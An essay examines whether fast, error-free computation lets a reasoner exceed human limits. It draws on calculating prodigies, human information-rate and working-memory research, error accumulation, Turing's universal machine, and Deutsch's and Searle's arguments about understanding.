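# Whether Speed and Exact Calculation Take a Reasoner Beyond Human Limits

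## What is being compared?

Multiplying two 20-digit numbers and deciding which approach to an unsolved problem is worth trying are different kinds of mental work. Long multiplication, which children learn in school, breaks the first task into 400 single-digit products, plus carrying and adding, and everyone who makes no mistakes gets the same 39- or 40-digit answer. Nobody has a procedure like that for choosing an approach. A mathematician may try a special case, look for a counterexample or switch to an easier question. She can start calculating only once she has a quantity to compute and some idea of what the result would settle.

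Computers calculate far faster than people and make almost no errors. Whether those two advantages take a reasoner beyond human limits depends on how much of reasoning anyone can turn into a step-by-step procedure.

Framing also changes how much calculation a problem needs. American Scientist's *Gauss's Day of Reckoning* (2006) retells a piece of lore about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. His teacher told the class to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100, which takes 99 additions if done in order. Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. A fast enough adder would have reached the answer just as soon by doing all 99 additions, so speed can stand in for insight when the longer method has few enough steps.

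A person can be exceptionally good at calculation without understanding mathematics well. Zacharias Dase, a nineteenth-century German who gave public exhibitions of mental arithmetic, multiplied two 20-digit numbers in his head in six minutes, according to *Johann Martin Zacharias Dase*, a biography on the history-of-mathematics site MacTutor. The mathematician Julius Petersen spent six weeks trying to teach him some of Euclid's propositions and failed. But a person can also have both abilities. *Arithmetical Prodigies* (Scripture, 1891) describes George Bidder, a calculating boy who won the mathematical prize at Edinburgh and became one of the leading engineers of his time.

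### The terms

A general reasoner is a person or system that can work on many kinds of problems, including kinds it has not met before. A pocket calculator is not one, however fast it runs. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) similarly defines intelligence, following earlier work, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Neither definition mentions speed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, divides general cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and problem solving. It leaves out speed because speed depends partly on how well a system thinks and partly on hardware and network connections. It still calls for evaluators to measure speed in all evaluations, since a self-driving car, for example, must spot hazards in time to respond.

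Exact computation means carrying out a fixed procedure step by step without error. Logicians have a strict notion of such a procedure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for it:

- it consists of a finite number of exact instructions;
- it produces the result in a finite number of steps, if nobody makes an error;
- a human being could carry it out, at least in principle, with nothing but paper and pencil;
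- it demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from the person doing so.

That list includes a human being because "computer" was once a job title. Before electronic machines, many thousands of people in business, government and research held that title and did numerical work by rote.

Serial speed is how many steps a reasoner completes in a given time when each step depends on the one before. Parallel capacity is how many independent steps it can carry out at once. The 20-digit multiplication involves both kinds of step. None of the 400 single-digit products depends on another, so 400 clerks could each compute one at the same time. But in the school method, each column's sum has to wait for the carry from the column to its right, so extra clerks help little with the addition.

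The brain relies heavily on parallel processing. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, which reprints a passage from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 cycles a second and that of a microprocessor at about two billion. Bostrom infers that anything the brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred sequential steps. Sotala calculates that a mind with serial processing 10% faster than its rival's would gain more than an extra month over a year. He says extra parallel capacity would let a mind follow more trains of thought at once and consider more when making a decision.

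The distinction matters as much for research as for arithmetic. In *TasteVal*, a test of skill at designing experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out that running computers for longer allows more rounds of learning from results, while using a bigger cluster allows only more experiments in each round.

A language model is an AI system that produces text one token at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. A token is often a word or part of a word. Numbers are also represented as tokens, and *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) notes that some models treat "147" as a single token, while others use one token for each digit. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A code interpreter is a tool that runs a program the model has written and returns the output.

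A language model can get arithmetic wrong even though the computer running it calculates reliably. When a user asks for 299 × 89, the computer does a vast amount of arithmetic on the model's internal numbers to produce a probability for each token that might come next. It need not run the multiplication procedure on 299 and 89 along the way. *Large Language Models* (2026) records a model answering this question with 26,911, when the true product is 26,611. Near misses of this kind are common in small models. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several small models nearly 17,000 multiplications without tools, and the wrong answers of one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1% on average.

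Writing out the steps helps. In *Large Language Models*, a model that had solved one of three problems solved all three when the prompt included a worked method for multiplication. But the model produces every written step, and *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that such methods still rely on the model getting the intermediate arithmetic right. A code interpreter removes that dependence because the computer does the multiplying, though the model must still write the right program.

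Newer models need the help less often. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, tried dozens of models on seven products, five times each. The hardest multiplied two nine-digit numbers, and in May 2025 no model solved it. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got 35 out of 35. That is an excellent record, but it doesn't guarantee correct answers as a multiplication program does. Computers can also give wrong answers while following their procedures correctly. In the 2025 run, the reference answer for the hardest product was wrong because the programming language JavaScript had rounded it, as its procedure specified.

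### Three senses of "beyond human limits"

In the weakest sense, a reasoner goes beyond human limits by doing the same thing sooner. Schumacher, an astronomer who tested Dase, gave him two eight-digit numbers, and Dase wrote down their product 54 seconds later. A computer needs far less than a thousandth of a second. Both get the same answer, and for many purposes the extra speed is only a convenience, but it matters more when the answer is needed by a deadline.

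A stronger sense of going beyond human limits is doing what no person could finish in a lifetime, or finish without error. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives the example of the truth-table test, which checks whether a logical formula is true for every combination of true and false among its basic statements. Each combination is one row of the table, and each added statement doubles the number of rows. Three statements need eight rows, and thirty need more than a billion. Checking one row a second without stopping, a person would need 34 years, and nobody would check that many rows without a mistake. A computer that checks a billion rows a second would take about one second. The same computer would need some forty trillion years for a hundred statements, so it has the same kind of practical limit as a person, but reaches it at a larger number of statements.

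Dase ran into this limit himself. In 1849 he proposed to find the factors of every number from seven million to ten million, and the Hamburg Academy of Sciences paid for the work after Gauss supported it. When he died in 1861, he had covered the first million and most of the next. A present-day laptop could produce the whole table in seconds. But a few more people with Dase's ability could also have finished it by taking a million numbers each, so showing that no one person could finish a task doesn't show that no group could. As for error, Scripture quotes Bidder's son, also named George, who multiplied two 15-digit numbers in his head and reckoned that four of the 29 digits in his answer were wrong. We would need to measure how slow and fallible people are in general, and prodigies are a poor sample for that.

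The strongest sense of going beyond human limits is doing what no person could do even with unlimited time. There are possible examples of this, but no clear ones. Bostrom suggests that a mind with a much larger working memory might "intuitively grasp complex relationships that humans can only fumblingly handle via plodding calculation", but he thereby grants that people can handle them. Burnell and colleagues mention abilities that some AI systems have and people lack, such as perceiving a scene through LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Yet a person with a printed list of LiDAR distances could plot them one at a time and, after enough weeks, work out where a wall is. She would lack the experience of seeing it at once, but it is not obvious that this leaves a problem she cannot solve. Whether either example qualifies depends largely on whether a patient person with enough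 paper has universality, the property of a machine that can carry out any procedure any computer can, given enough time and memory.

### Three baselines

The phrase "enough paper" shows that the human side of the comparison needs to be defined as carefully as the word "beyond". Suppose a language model with a code interpreter does the 20-digit multiplication almost at once. Whether that is beyond human limits depends on whether the person works alone, with pencil and paper, or with a computer.

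The model looks superhuman compared with a person working alone. Most people cannot do the multiplication in their heads because they would have to hold dozens of digits in mind while producing more, and extra time would not help much. Against a prodigy like Dase, the gap is only six minutes. With pencil and paper, a careful adult can work through the 400 products and check them, so the model is only faster and less likely to make a mistake. Paper helps the prodigy too. Dase took eight and three-quarter hours to multiply two 100-digit numbers mentally, and Gauss remarked that a skilled reckoner with pencil and paper could have done it in about half the time. A person with a computer can type in the original two numbers and read off the same 40 digits, which leaves almost no difference between her and the model.

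Equal tools are therefore the fair arrangement if the aim is to learn about the reasoner. Otherwise the result mostly measures the value of a computer, which is already known. Burnell and colleagues require, as a minimum, that people in baseline studies get the same tools as the AI systems. They require this even though they favor testing an AI system whole, including its built-in tools, because its parts are often undisclosed and hard to separate. They admit that testing this way is rather like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator. They also concede that some tools invalidate some tests. For example, a system that can search the internet for historical events is no longer showing what it remembers about them.

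Evaluations don't always give models and humans the same tools. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* objects that the developer, xAI, reported results with a Python tool on two mathematics competitions that contestants are meant to take by hand. For *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch AI had to test the model through an app that gave it code execution and web search. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the people who set the human scores on one group of AI research tasks had AI tools, which may have made their scores too high. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks evaluators to state how much time and which tools the human participants had.

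The comparison also depends on which people take part. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and the sample, which often consists of whoever was easy to recruit. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Jaffe and Sherburn instead recruited 24 specialists and kept the best attempt on each task.

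Their study is a good example of comparing judgment with equal tools. People and models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent implemented everything, within the same limit of 40 hours on one processor. The people designed their experiments without AI help. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached comparable scores with less than half the experimental computing time, a ratio of 2.3, though the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The tasks came with a fixed problem and quick feedback, so the study didn't test how well either group chooses problems. Even so, models can evidently also do well at deciding what to try next.

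A comparison can go further and give the people a language model. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents for business tasks, two people attempted each task with an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the automated agent used. The agent trailed the better of the two people on most tasks, and neither side was consistently ahead. Two people per task is a small sample, but because both sides used the same model, any lead the people had came from what they added to the model.

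## How slow and how fallible is unaided human reasoning?

On Bostrom's figures, a microprocessor is ten million times faster than a single neuron, but the brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working at once. If each neuron fired once a second, the brain would produce about fifty firings for every cycle of the processor, and each firing would reach about a thousand connections to other neurons.

Nobody has a reliable way to convert the brain's activity into computer operations. *Artificial Stupidity* reports one estimate that matching everything a person does would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and another, from Bostrom, that the brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second, a figure a thousand times higher.

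What a person can do with all those neurons depends on the task. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) point out in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* that tying a shoelace draws on many millions of signals from the muscles, tendons, eyes and inner ear, which the brain handles in parallel without conscious attention. Reading and calculating take a person's full attention, so she can't do two such tasks at once. Korteling and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because evolution has had more than a billion years to tune nervous systems for perception and movement, while abstract reasoning is probably less than 100,000 years old. The ten-million-fold gap therefore matters most for long tasks in which each step depends on the one before, like the carries in an addition.

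### Ten bits a second

We can avoid the hardware question by measuring what the whole person gets done. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behavior runs at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits are enough to pick out one option from 1,024.

They count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits each key. An advanced typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which gives 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which suggests that they depend on this predictability. But 120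 words a minute is exceptional. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study in which 168,000 volunteers averaged 51, or about 4 bits a second by the same arithmetic.

Zheng and Meister answer the objection that the typist's fingers are slow, not her mind, with feats in which people take in information before acting on it. In 2023 Tommy Cherry looked at a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorized the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits a second, and the record holder for memorizing binary digits managed about 5. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister concludes that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

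Ten bits a second is a rough figure, and it depends on what one counts. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits a second to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. Speech carries about 39 bits a second counted by its sounds but only about 13 counted by its words, according to research cited in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). Even a figure five times higher would be small compared with the roughly 1.6 billion bits a second that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit. Zheng and Meister are interested in this gap, which means the brain uses roughly one bit in every hundred million it receives.

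The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people standing and walking, and that counting them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in 2025, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. But Sauerbrei also told the newspaper that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. The two positions are compatible if the 10 bits measure only choices, which is how Jiang (2026) reads the figure in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes finely timed work by the fingers, eyes and sense of touch, but it counts as only one choice among a few. Jiang leaves open whether a faster stream of plans or ideas runs behind the choices, while Zheng and Meister think the feeling of having one is an illusion.

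The figure of 10 bits a second is also limited as a measure of reasoning, because it reflects how many alternatives a person decides between, not how much work the decision takes. Someone who starts with no idea whether a conjecture is true and spends a week finding out gains one bit. The figure is therefore good evidence that people take in and give out information slowly, but weaker evidence about how much inference they do in between.

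Other evidence indicates that deliberate thought is serial. When people face two tasks in quick succession, they consistently have to delay the second. Zheng and Meister add that even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time, although considering them all at once would be a powerful advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't. Choosing also takes longer when there are more options. *Artificial Stupidity* describes Hick's law, which says that decision time rises linearly with the information in the choice. Each doubling of the number of equally likely options adds about a fifth of a second at the 5 bits a second that Zheng and Meister list for such experiments.

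### Holding numbers in mind

People often fail at mental arithmetic because they lose track of the numbers, not because they are too slow. To multiply 47 by 86, a person might work out 6 × 47 = 282, then 80 × 47 = 3,760, and add the two to get 4,042. Each step is easy, but it is hard to remember 282 and the original numbers while working out the rest.

In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the capacity of working memory at about four chunks. A chunk is any group familiar enough to hold as a single item. For example, 1066 is one chunk to someone who knows the date of the Norman conquest, and up to four to someone who doesn't. George Miller's older and better-known figure is seven, plus or minus two. Cowan's is lower because he relied on experiments that keep people from rehearsing the items or combining them into larger groups.

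Even single-digit sums take longer as the numbers grow. In *A Chronometric Analysis of Simple Addition* (1972), Groen and Parkman found that young children took about 0.4 seconds longer to answer for each increase of one in the smaller number, as they would if they were counting up. For adults the increase was about 0.02 seconds, too fast for counting, so adults presumably remember most of the answers. Longer sums also lead to mistakes. In *The Role of Short-Term Working Memory in Mental Arithmetic* (1978), Graham Hitch found that people adding multi-digit numbers made more errors the longer they had to hold a figure in memory before using it.

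Dase's times suggest that practice moves this limit but does not remove it. Long multiplication of two eight-digit numbers takes 64 single-digit products, so his 54 seconds come to about 0.8 seconds per product. He multiplied two 20-digit numbers in six minutes, or 0.9 seconds for each of 400 products. Two 100-digit numbers took him eight and three-quarter hours, or more than three seconds for each of 10,000 products. The single-digit products were no harder at that length, so the extra time probably went on keeping track of the rest of the calculation, and perhaps on breaks.

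### How errors accumulate

Suppose a calculation has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent of one another. The chance that every step is right is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step calculation comes out entirely right 37% of the time. The table shows how quickly that chance falls for longer calculations. The middle column is for a calculation with as many steps as there are single-digit products in the 20-digit multiplication.

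| Chance of error at each step | 100 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 2% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

A reasoner needs an error rate below 0.07%, or about one slip in 1,400 steps, to have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. The formula applies to any fallible reasoner, including language models. It also shows why exactness matters, since a person who gets 99% of single-digit multiplications right has almost no chance of multiplying two 20-digit numbers correctly at the first attempt.

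The formula assumes that nobody checks the work, and checking greatly improves the result. Suppose two people each make errors on 1% of steps, compare answers after every step and redo any step on which they disagree. A mistake survives only if both make the same one, which happens on at most about one step in 10,000. The chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% for one person alone to 99% for the pair, with a little more than twice the work. Comparing only at the end is much less efficient, because both would finish without error only 13% of the time. For some problems, the final answer is easy to test. Someone who has found the factors of a large number can check them by multiplying. If the test is completely reliable, a method that works 37% of the time needs fewer than three attempts on average.

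All of this depends on the two people making different mistakes. If both misremember 7 × 8 as 54, they will agree on the wrong answer every time. People share many errors of judgment in this way. Korteling and colleagues describe more than 200 cognitive biases, which are systematic distortions that affect most people similarly. In anchoring, for example, people's estimates shift toward information they encountered earlier. Asking ten people instead of one helps little if the same anchor has influenced all ten.

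The people who computed mathematical tables by hand checked their work, but many errors still reached print. In an 1834 article in the *Edinburgh Review*, Dionysius Lardner counted about 3,700 acknowledged errors in forty volumes of tables. Some of the published corrections were also wrong. These tables were for navigators, astronomers and engineers, who would usually have had no reason to suspect any particular entry.

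In 1873, William Shanks published pi to 707 decimal places after years of calculation. In the 1940s, D. F. Ferguson recalculated it with a different formula and found that Shanks's digits were wrong from the 528th place onward. Each stage built on earlier figures, so a single slip could spoil everything after it, and the error went unnoticed for some seventy years. Even so, Shanks must have been extraordinarily careful. His method required him to divide numbers hundreds of digits long more than a thousand times, which took roughly half a million single-digit steps. To have an even chance of finishing without an error, he would have had to leave fewer than about 1.4 errors uncorrected per million steps.

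### Do fast calculators reason better?

People who calculate quickly do not always reason well. Bidder did both, but Dase, another calculating prodigy, could not learn Euclid. Oliver Sacks, in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), described twins with a measured IQ of about 60 who could name the day of the week for dates thousands of years away but could not reliably add or subtract. People who have such a striking skill and a serious mental disability are known as savants. The calendar repeats in regular cycles, so a person can become very good at naming days without being good at arithmetic in general.

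A calculating prodigy's speed may not come from a faster brain. In *Speed of Information Processing in a Calculating Prodigy* (1990), the psychologist Arthur Jensen reported tests of the Indian mental calculator Shakuntala Devi. She could extract roots of very large numbers in seconds, yet her reaction times on elementary tasks, such as responding to a light, were unexceptional. This suggests that her speed came from practice and a large store of number facts. It is only one case, but if calculating speed depended mainly on how fast the brain handles simple steps, her reaction times should have been unusually fast.

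People who perform simple mental tasks faster tend to have higher intelligence scores, but the relationship is weak. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and Speed of Information-Processing*, reviewed 172 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24. Squared, that means differences in speed are associated with only about 6% of the variation in scores. The correlation also does not show that either causes the other, since good general health, for instance, could improve both.

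The link between intelligence and speed can reverse on harder problems. *Learning How Network Structure Shapes Decision-Making for Bio-Inspired Computing* (Schirner et al., 2023) studied 650 people who had taken a test of completing visual patterns. Those with higher intelligence scores were quicker on the easy items but took longer on the hard ones. In the study's simulations of brain networks, networks whose regions were less well synchronized tended to reach decisions before combining all the evidence. This may explain the human result, but there are simpler explanations. People who can't see how to begin a hard problem may guess and move on, while those who can see a way forward have a reason to keep working.

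These results show that people differ in how well they use their time, and that this difference matters more than the small differences in how fast their brains run. They don't rule out an advantage for a faster mind. A person who needs three minutes for a hard problem would presumably like to have the same thoughts in one. The range of speeds among people is also tiny compared with the gap between a person and a computer, so correlations among people are weak evidence about a mind a thousand times faster.

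### What the limits did to human thinking

Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that the slowness and small memory that handicap human reasoning also explain why human intelligence takes the form it does. He names limits on time, computation and communication, and derives familiar features of human thought from each.

People have limited time to learn from experience. A lifetime provides less than a million hours of it, and anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would not have survived that many encounters. People therefore need strong built-in expectations about the world so that they can learn from a few examples. Machines can often learn with weaker expectations and more data. Griffiths calculates that the 400 billion tokens of text used to train the language model GPT-3 would take more than 5,000 years to say aloud.

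People have limited computation, so they have to break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's Cube need around 50 moves and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side. Every position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions follow no pattern simple enough for a person to learn, while the human methods fit in a short booklet. Griffiths concludes that intelligence does not require subgoals, because a mind with enough computing power could plan all the way to the final goal. He suggests this is one reason expert Go players have found some moves by AI systems alien. The systems chose those moves for a small expected advantage many turns later, and no nearer goal explained them.

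Human communication is limited because no one can copy the contents of one brain into another. People get around this by talking, teaching and writing, and by building institutions such as scientific journals, so that later generations can continue work on problems too big for one lifetime. Computers can copy what one system has learned directly to another. A mind free of all three limits might therefore have little use for language, teaching or subgoals. Griffiths regards such a mind as having a different kind of intelligence, because it would be solving different problems.

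The argument is persuasive about where human habits come from, but less so about how completely a faster mind could drop them. For many problems, no machine has enough computation to plan all the way to the end. Go has too many possible games for a program to search them all, so Go programs have to judge unfinished positions, as human players do. Language models have read far more text than any person could, yet they also often do better when they write out intermediate steps.

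Griffiths's own account of efficient thinking suggests a more gradual change. On that account, a reasoner should choose the computations whose expected benefit to its decision most outweighs the time and effort they require. If thinking took a thousandth of the time and effort, it would be worth examining more possibilities before acting, and the reasoner could directly solve some problems that once needed subgoals. It would still have to divide up larger problems.

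## Is any problem out of reach of a slow reasoner with unlimited time?

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Alan Turing (1936) modelled his computing machines on a human clerk working on squared paper. He replaced the paper with a single long strip of squares, since a clerk can rearrange any calculation to fit on one line. He assumed that the clerk uses a finite set of symbols, sees only a limited number of squares at a glance and has a finite number of "states of mind". People do have these limits. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.

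The clerk's next step depends only on the symbols he is looking at and his state of mind. He may change a symbol or look at a nearby square, and his state of mind may change. A table can therefore describe all of his behavior. Turing's first example is a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, leaving a blank square after each digit for rough work.

| State | What to do | Next state |
|---|---|---|
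| 1 | Print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | Move right | 3 |
| 3 | Print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | Move right | 1 |

A machine that follows the table can do the clerk's job, and Turing showed that a single machine can do the job of every such machine. He turned each table into a code number (47 digits for the table above) and designed a universal machine that reads another machine's code from its tape and prints whatever that machine would print. The universal machine's own table never changes and fills only a few pages of his paper.

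Turing admitted that his argument that machines can do whatever clerks can do rested on intuition about clerks. The converse, that clerks can do whatever machines can do, needs hardly any argument, because anyone who can read a symbol, find a row in a table and write another symbol can carry out the steps of the universal machine. A person with enough paper and time can therefore execute any program, including one that runs a language model, so a computer adds no new kind of procedure.

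### A trillion steps

Suppose a program takes a trillion steps. A computer that does a billion steps a second finishes in about 17 minutes. A clerk who does one step a second and never sleeps needs about 31,700 years. A million clerks could split the work and finish in under 12 days, but only if the steps were independent.

Turing assumed a clerk who never makes mistakes. To have an even chance of completing a trillion steps without an error, a real clerk would have to average fewer than 0.7 errors per trillion steps. That is two million times stricter than the standard Shanks needed for his digits of pi.

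But a patient clerk can make up for being unreliable by repeating his work. Suppose he gets 1% of steps wrong, does each step seven times, and starts the step over unless all seven results agree. If his errors are independent, a wrong result gets through at most about once in 100 trillion steps. He would then have about a 99% chance of getting the whole calculation right, though it would take him about 240,000 years.

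So a person with unlimited time could carry out any computation, and in that strongest sense none is beyond human limits. But in a life of eighty years, a person could complete only as many steps as the computer does in 2.5 seconds.

### Problems that no procedure solves

Some problems have no general procedure for solving them, so neither speed nor unlimited time helps. Turing gave the example of testing other machines. Some machines print digits forever, like the one in the table, while others print a few and then get stuck. There is no general procedure for telling from a machine's code number which kind it is.

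Turing proved that no such tester can exist. If one did, someone could build a machine, H, that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses the tester to pick out the codes of machines that print forever. H prints the first digit of the first such machine's output, the second digit of the second machine's output, and so on.

H has a code number too, and it eventually reaches that number. If the tester reports that H gets stuck, H skips itself and carries on printing, so the tester is wrong. If the tester reports that H prints forever, H's next digit, say its 500th, has to be the 500th digit of its own output. To find that digit, H must compute its own first 500 digits, which brings it back to the same instruction. H therefore never prints the digit, and the tester is wrong again.

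Turing used this result to show that no general procedure can decide whether a statement in formal logic is provable, either. Finding such a procedure was the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, of his title. The proof does not depend on how fast the tester runs. But it rules out only a procedure that works in every case, and a person or a computer may still show that a particular machine never gets stuck.

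The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose thought that people could escape limits of this kind. A related theorem by Kurt Gödel implies that a computer reasoning by fixed formal rules can't prove that those rules are consistent. Lucas and Penrose held that human mathematicians can see that they are. If they were right, a slow person could do something that no computer could. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) summarizes the main replies: human mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to a computer that is allowed to make mistakes too.

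### Deutsch's argument

Turing's result is about procedures. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, draws a much larger conclusion from it, that no mind could understand anything that people in principle cannot. In a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, he is answering the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch gave a fuller version of his answer to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch* (2022). It runs roughly as follows:

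1. The brain is a universal computer, so only speed and memory limit which programs it can run.
2. People can make up for a lack of speed or memory with tools. They already use pencil and paper, and if someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
3. Special brain hardware makes no difference. If one part of the brain supplied mathematical insight, for example, it would still be connected to the rest by electrical and chemical signals, and an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it.
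4. Another mind could then surpass people only by grasping explanations that no amount of added hardware would let them grasp. Deutsch rejects this possibility because he thinks it amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which he compares to an appeal to the supernatural.
5. People can therefore understand whatever any mind can. Deutsch calls them universal explainers, and expects a truly general AI to be one too.

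The first three steps are plausible if a computer can simulate everything the brain does, but the fourth is much weaker. A chimpanzee's failure to understand quantum theory doesn't make the world inexplicable, so it is hard to see why a human failure to understand something else would.

Deutsch could reply that the chimpanzee has the right hardware but lacks the right program. He told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human mind. But if such changes are allowed, apes can in principle understand quantum theory too, and the claim that people can understand everything no longer distinguishes them from apes. The claim is interesting only if it means that people could understand everything through learning and extra speed and memory, without anyone rewriting their minds.

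Deutsch argues that anyone who claims there is a limit has to explain why it exists, as Turing did for his tester. He adds that even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still name it and study its properties. They would lose some predictions but still understand the law. It is fair to ask people who believe in limits for an explanation, but the lack of a good argument for a limit doesn't prove that there isn't one. Deutsch also accepts that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble.

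### What "in principle" can hide

Deutsch concedes that some versions of the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. He counts this as a limit of time and memory, separate from the question of what a mind can do.

Aaronson thinks philosophers pass over such long running times too quickly. He compares the gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. One of his examples, from a letter Gödel wrote in 1956, is the problem of finding out whether a statement has a proof of 1,000 symbols or fewer. If the proof is written in 0s and 1s, a computer can check every possibility. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, a number with 302 digits, and the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation before any computer gets through them.

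Another of Aaronson's examples shows how little "possible in principle" can mean. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer or a person and tries to tell which it is. Any conversation has a finite length, so a computer could pass the test by using a table that lists a suitable next reply for every possible partial conversation. The table wouldn't fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a clerk with unlimited time and paper could look up the same replies. By this standard, the clerk can match any finite performance by any mind, however little he has in common with it.

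The best reply is that machines face these demands too, as they do with large truth tables. Aaronson says the problems computer scientists call intractable seem to be at least as hard for people as for computers. In the same time, a computer a billion times faster than the clerk could search for proofs only about 30 symbols longer.

That reply works for the largest problems but not for the trillion-step program, which a computer can finish in a few hours and a clerk can't finish at all. A person can keep up with the computer only by using one. Deutsch would agree, since his second step says that people will use the machine. But then people keep up because they have computers, and it makes no practical difference that they could in principle have done the work on paper. Whether this counts as a human ability again depends on the baseline, a question Aaronson raises when he asks why pencil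 and paper should be allowed if a computer is not.

### Following steps without understanding them

The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People outside send in questions written in Chinese. The person follows the rules, which never give the meaning of any character, and sends back answers that seem fluent. Searle argued that since this person understands no Chinese, a computer doesn't come to understand it just by running a program.

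Turing's clerk is in the same position. Suppose a superhuman physicist's mind could be written as a program. The clerk could run it on paper for millions of years and end up with a correct theory that no human had thought of, while knowing no physics.

A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that in kindergarten he could have learned the rules for combining "true" and "false". Any computation can be built out of those rules, so he could have performed every computational step. But he couldn't have followed an explanation of how group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, applies to the physics of semiconductors. He would have had no idea why he was doing any of the steps, and if he had forgotten part of the explanation, he couldn't have worked it out again.

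Some of Searle's critics reply that the rules themselves could amount to a mind. In one version, described by Aaronson, Searle's story encourages us to picture something like the giant table of replies, which obviously understands nothing. A program small and fast enough to be practical would need to represent concepts and learn new ones, so it is less obvious that it understands nothing. This may be a good answer to Searle, but it doesn't help Deutsch, because the clerk still wouldn't understand the physics even if the program did.

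Deutsch has a better answer in his second step, where the extra hardware speeds up a person's own thinking. The participant with the kindergarten example accepts that he could come to understand anything if hardware were added slowly enough for his thoughts to run seamlessly across all of it. He adds that his future self might not be able to explain what he had understood to his present self. So this answer supports Deutsch's conclusion only for people who have been changed a great deal.

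Deutsch needs a version of Turing's result that applies to understanding if his claim is to hold for people as they are. Turing argued that a clerk never needs complicated states of mind, because he can write more symbols on the paper instead. Perhaps people can likewise always break a difficult explanation into pieces small enough to hold in mind. Mathematicians often do this. Once they have understood a lemma, a minor result proved on the way to a larger one, they can hold it in mind as a single chunk.

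Nobody has shown that every explanation can be broken up like this, or produced one that can't be. As another participant in the discussion points out, people could hardly think of an idea that people can't think. At most, they could notice that they were confused.

### Who writes the program?

A universal machine does nothing useful until someone gives it a program. Deutsch makes this point in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* (2023), published by Joseph Walker. He says universality proves that some program would make a computer generally intelligent, but that the real problem is creating the knowledge needed to write it. Similarly, a clerk who can run any program he is given could not necessarily have invented it.

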